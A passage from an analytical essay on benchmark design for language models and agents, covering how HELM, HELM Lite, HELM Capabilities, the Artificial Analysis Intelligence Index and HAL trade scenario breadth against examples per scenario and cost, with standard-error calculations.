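Carefully built benchmarks contain such mistakes too. After Kelly and colleagues removed tasks that people found difficult, 251 families remained. A further audit eliminated 115 of them (46%) because of ambiguous questions, wrong reference answers, grading problems or variants that changed the task. If checking takes most of the effort, a builder may have to choose between a few hundred verified questions and several thousand unverified ones. The larger set would have smaller error bars, but the verified set could still give a more accurate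 score.

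## What benchmark builders chose to cut

The HELM team could not afford to test all of OpenAI's models as fully as it had planned. To decide what to leave out, it gave every run a priority from 1 (highest) to 4 and tested all the models only on runs with priority 1 or 2. The idea came from BIG-bench Lite, a set of 24 tasks that BIG-bench's organisers picked from more than 200 so that developers could test a model cheaply.

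Both schemes save money by leaving out datasets, which Perlitz and colleagues later advised against. With the illustrative values from sampling theory, 16 scenarios of 1,000 examples each give a standard error of 2.06 points for one model's lead over another. Halving the number of examples per scenario raises it to 2.11 points, while halving the number of scenarios raises it to 2.91.

The HELM team's cuts were milder than this comparison suggests. A run could cover part of a dataset, so the team could set priorities within it. For example, it could give Civil Comments as a whole a low priority but the comments about nonbinary people a higher one, to make sure it measured unfairness towards that group. Nearly every model still ran on nearly all of the 16 core scenarios, so the main ranking lost little breadth. The team also considered coverage when choosing what to cut, whereas the IBM experiments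 dropped scenarios at random.

The team admitted that its priorities were subjective and that a scenario's value depends on which others are in the benchmark. It suggested that later researchers treat the choice as a knapsack problem, in which one picks the most valuable set of items that fits under a weight limit. The standard version gives each item a fixed value, but a second news summarisation dataset is worth much less once the benchmark includes the first, so a builder would have to recalculate the values after every choice.

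### HELM Lite

In December 2023, the HELM team released HELM Lite, which it described as lightweight yet broad. The announcement by Liang and colleagues lists the changes from the original HELM.

| Choice | Effect | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 11 of the 16 core scenarios left out | Less breadth | Cost, for the search scenarios; a separate benchmark was to cover safety |
| 5 of LegalBench's 162 tasks | Less breadth within a scenario | Efficiency |
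| 5 of MMLU's 57 subjects | None, as the original HELM used the same five | Efficiency |
| One set of demonstrations instead of three | Fewer repeats | Simplicity |
| No copies of examples with typos or changes of dialect | Fewer calls per example | Robustness and fairness scores had closely followed accuracy |
| At most 1,000 examples | None, as the original HELM had the same limit | None |
| Medicine, law and translation added | More breadth | Room for new domains |

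HELM Lite also moved two mathematics datasets from the targeted tests into the main ranking, for a total of ten scenarios if both versions of the Google-queries test are counted. It covers more subject areas than the original core set but fewer kinds of task. It dropped summarisation, search, sentiment analysis and toxicity detection, all of which HELM's map of uses had included.

The team dropped search because it was very expensive to run. If one of 16 scenarios takes half of all the calls, dropping it raises the standard error from 2.06 to 2.12 points. Cutting it to 100 examples instead saves nearly as much money and gives a standard error of 2.09. The difference in precision is negligible, but with 100 examples the benchmark would still have covered search.

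The five MMLU subjects are easier to defend because redundancy studies found MMLU's subjects nearly interchangeable for ranking models. There is no comparable evidence here for LegalBench, where the team kept only five of 162 tasks (3%). At 1,000 examples each, five tasks take 5,000 calls, enough for about 30 examples from each of the 162. That would have covered far more legal work, but someone would have had to set up and check 162 tasks instead of five.

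Liang and colleagues accepted that using a single set of demonstrations makes individual results noisier, but hoped that the overall results would stay stable. The original HELM data mostly support this. The gaps between sets are small and imply a standard deviation of roughly 2 points per scenario. Over ten scenarios, going from three sets to one therefore raises the standard error of one model's lead over another only from about 2.6 points to 2.7.

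The exception is the scenario that uses Google queries with Wikipedia passages, where the gaps were much larger. HELM Lite kept this scenario with a single set of five solved questions as demonstrations, so a model's score on it may depend heavily on which questions the team picked, unless newer models are less sensitive to that choice.

Perlitz and colleagues recommend drawing new demonstrations for every test question, which would average out much of this error without extra model calls. The HELM team deliberately used the same demonstrations for every question in the original benchmark. It argued that users with only a few solved examples have to reuse them, so changing the demonstrations for each question would hide a weakness that users experience. That is a good reason to measure how much scores depend on the choice of demonstrations, but a benchmark with only one set can't measure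 that either.

The new subject areas produced different winners. GPT-4 led the overall ranking and the legal scenario, GPT-4 Turbo led in medicine, and Writer's Palmyra X V3 led in translation. Some of these leads may be noise, and Liang and colleagues advise caution about the translation result because of its scoring method. Still, knowing only the overall winner would have been little help to a reader choosing a model for one of these fields.

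### HELM Capabilities and the end of new evaluations

The project's next general leaderboard, HELM Capabilities (2025), has only five scenarios. The release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of helm* list them as GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, WildBench (open-ended user requests) and Omni-MATH (olympiad-level mathematics). HELM's *Reproducing Leaderboards*, a page of leaderboard settings, gives the same limit of 1,000 examples as before and one set of demonstrations.

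The main ranking went from 16 scenarios to ten and then five, while the limit stayed at 1,000 examples per scenario. This is the opposite of the IBM advice. With the illustrative values, five scenarios of 1,000 examples each give a standard error of 3.7 points, while 16 scenarios with the same total number of examples would give 2.2. This comparison assumes that the team could have found 11 more scenarios that still separated strong models, which was harder in 2025 than in 2022. The choice of IFEval fits the evidence, since Sha and Zhao found that it overlapped least with the other tests on the Open LLM Leaderboard.

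Much of the lost breadth reappeared in separate leaderboards. The settings page lists ones for safety, medicine, Arabic, Southeast Asian languages, images and other areas. A hospital can consult the medical leaderboard, but no single ranking combines them all. Trade-offs also differ among the leaderboards. The MMLU leaderboard sets the priority threshold at 4, so it drops nothing, and allows 10,000 examples. ToRR, a test of reasoning about tables, uses 100.

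HELM Capabilities also replaced the mean win rate with the mean score, after putting all scenario scores on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's result therefore no longer changes when someone adds a weak competitor, but scenarios where models' scores vary widely now influence the ranking more.

The project's long-document leaderboard shows how much this can matter. Stanford CRFM (2025) tested models on five tasks with 100 examples each, using inputs of up to about 128,000 words. Scores spanned 35 points on one question-answering task but less than 7 on summarising novels. The table compares the published mean scores of the top five models with mean win rates recalculated from the same results for all 11 models, counting a tie as half a win.

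| Model | Mean score | Rank | Mean win rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.588 | 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.530 | 2 | 0.65 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.527 | 3 | 0.70 | 3 |
| Palmyra X5 | 0.525 | 4 | 0.67 | 4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.519 | 5 | 0.72 | 2 |

The models in second and fifth place swap positions depending on the formula. Their scores, 1.1 points apart, are too close to rank them reliably, because a score based on 500 examples has a standard error of up to about 2 points.

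For HELM Arabic, Stanford CRFM sampled 1,000 examples from each subset to reduce the imbalance between large and small subsets, a reason for limiting examples that is separate from saving money.

Stanford CRFM's maintenance policy ended new evaluations in June 2026. In it, CRFM warns that scenarios may break as companies change their software interfaces or withdraw models. Somebody therefore has to keep every scenario working after it is added, and a broad benchmark has more of them to maintain. The formula for the best number of examples leaves out this upkeep because it counts the resources needed to add a scenario only once.

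### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Current suites devote much of their budget to testing agents. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index. The figures below are for version 5.0.1, from November 2026, and come from the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

| Test | Content | Tasks | Attempts at each | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
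| AA-Briefcase | Business projects lasting several weeks | 91 | 1 | 15% |
| AutomationBench-AA | Work across several business apps | 657 | 1 | 5% |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long professional documents | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to open-source software | 132 | 3 | 15% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Tasks on a computer's command line | 66 | 3 | 10% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific tasks on the command line | 70 | 3 | 15% |
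| CritPt v2, hard subset | Physics research problems | 40 | 5 | 10% |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual questions | 3,000 | 1 | 15% |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult questions in many fields | 1,000 | 1 | 10% |

The total is 5,156 tasks and 6,252 attempts per model. The two sets of plain questions make up more than three quarters of the tasks but only a quarter of the weight. The four coding and science tests have only 308 tasks but make up half the weight.

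Because of this imbalance, extra examples would help mainly in the coding and science tests. If σ is 0.5, the choice of tasks gives a model's lead a standard error of about 1.5 points, nearly all of it from those tests. This estimate covers eight tests and leaves out AA-Briefcase, which uses ratings instead of right and wrong answers. Cutting AA-Omniscience from 3,000 questions to 300 would raise the standard error by less than 0.1 points, but it would leave too few questions to compare models on individual subjects.

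AA-Briefcase may also provide less information than 91 independent tasks would, because its 91 tasks come from only four business projects. If tasks from the same project are as weakly correlated as SWE-bench tasks from the same repository, at about 0.04, the 91 tasks provide about as much information as 49 independent ones. At a correlation of 0.1, they provide as much as 29.

For CritPt, Artificial Analysis kept the 40 hardest of 70 problems and runs each five times, for 200 attempts. Running all 70 three times would take 210 attempts. If the variance between problems and the variance between attempts at the same problem are both 0.1, the standard error of a model's score is 5.5 points with the hard subset and 4.4 with the full set. The hard subset could still separate the leading models better if nearly all of them solve the other 30 problems.

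The index also changes quickly, and none of the ten tests in the January 2026 version remained in the same form by November. Artificial Analysis replaced some with harder versions and dropped others. In June, it removed IFBench, which tests whether models follow precise instructions, and gave more weight to tests of agents. Because IFEval overlaps little with other tests, removing IFBench may have reduced breadth more than dropping another knowledge test would have. Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench separately.

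### When one example costs dollars

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), from Princeton University, supplied much of the data for Hardy and colleagues' study of agent reliability. It has nine benchmarks with 1,117 tasks in total. The smallest, AssistantBench, has 33 web research tasks, and the largest, USACO, has 307 competition programming problems. HAL's builders kept the breadth and cut the number of examples, as the IBM study advises. They used only some of the original tasks for four of the benchmarks, reducing SWE-bench Verified, for example, from 500 tasks to 50.

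*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) notes that the evaluation still cost about $40,000, with only one run of each combination of model and scaffold. That covered 21,730 attempts by nine models, at an average of $1.84 each. At that price, testing one model with one scaffold on all nine benchmarks costs about $2,000.

By comparison, J1-Jumbo, the model that cost the most in fees in the original HELM, came to about 2 cents per call if it made the average number of calls. An agent attempt on HAL therefore costs roughly 100 times as much. Under the earlier formula, if the price of an example rises 100-fold and the set-up cost stays the same, the best number of examples per scenario falls by a factor of ten. A builder who once wanted 1,000 examples should now want about 100, which is close to HAL's average of 124.

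Agent benchmarks, however, probably take more work to set up because they need working software, files and automatic checks of the result. That pushes the best number of examples per benchmark back up, since a builder who has to construct a simulated company for every new benchmark can't add breadth as easily as one who downloads another set of exam questions.

Some tasks are much longer than a typical HAL attempt. On AA-Briefcase, a model may take up to 500 turns per task, each requiring at least one call. If a turn costs 4 cents, a task that uses all 500 costs $20, about as much as it cost to run J1-Jumbo once on a scenario of 1,000 examples.

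The cost of running an example also depends on the model. *Benchmarking Costs Climb*, a news item from the time of OpenAI's o1 models, reports that Artificial Analysis spent about $5,200 testing 12 reasoning models and $2,400 testing more than 80 others. That is about $430 per reasoning model and less than $30 per other model. Reasoning models write much more text before they answer, so even an ordinary question costs more to run.

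Since June 2026, Artificial Analysis has published a cost per task for each model, which is the total cost of running the index divided by the number of tasks (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Most tasks in the current version are single questions, so the average probably understates the cost of an agent task.

### Making agent benchmarks cheaper

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* looks for tasks that a builder can remove without changing the ranking. Builders can cut less from agent benchmarks than from question sets, because most agent benchmarks have only dozens or hundreds of tasks. For a system with 50% accuracy, cutting 50 random tasks to 15 raises the standard error of its score from about 7 percentage points to 13.

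The paper therefore keeps tasks of medium difficulty, which are the most informative under item response theory. If all tasks discriminate equally well, one with a 50% success rate gives as much information as about three with a success rate of 90%, or 13 with a rate of 98%. Across eight benchmarks, this rule preserved rankings better than the alternatives tested. Its results were also stable, while those of random and greedy selection varied a lot.

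Like most methods for shrinking question sets, the rule needs past results. It also aims to preserve the whole ranking. A task that only a tenth of systems can do is nearly useless for ranking most of them but may be the best one for separating the top two. Artificial Analysis made the opposite choice with CritPt and kept the hard problems.

*EarlyEval* (2026) proposes shortening attempts instead of removing tasks. Its method predicts the outcome while an agent is still working and stops the attempt once further steps are unlikely to change the result. Fixed turn limits are a cruder way to shorten attempts. Artificial Analysis found that its turn limits on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench mostly affected models stuck in unsuccessful loops. However, a predictor trained on agents that rarely recover from a bad start could be unfair to one that often does.

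Hardy and colleagues estimate that dividing tasks across benchmarks with reliability in mind could cut costs by up to 83%. Within single benchmarks, they projected a reliability of at least 0.93 for rankings of complete systems (a model plus its scaffold), but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the underlying models, whose order can change with the scaffold.

HAL's builders ran into this problem on CORE-Bench, where agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers. Princeton University's *HAL* page reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better with a scaffold based on Claude Code than with the one the builders had used, especially after they corrected some grading errors by hand. They then declared the benchmark solved, and they have paused adding new models to the leaderboard.
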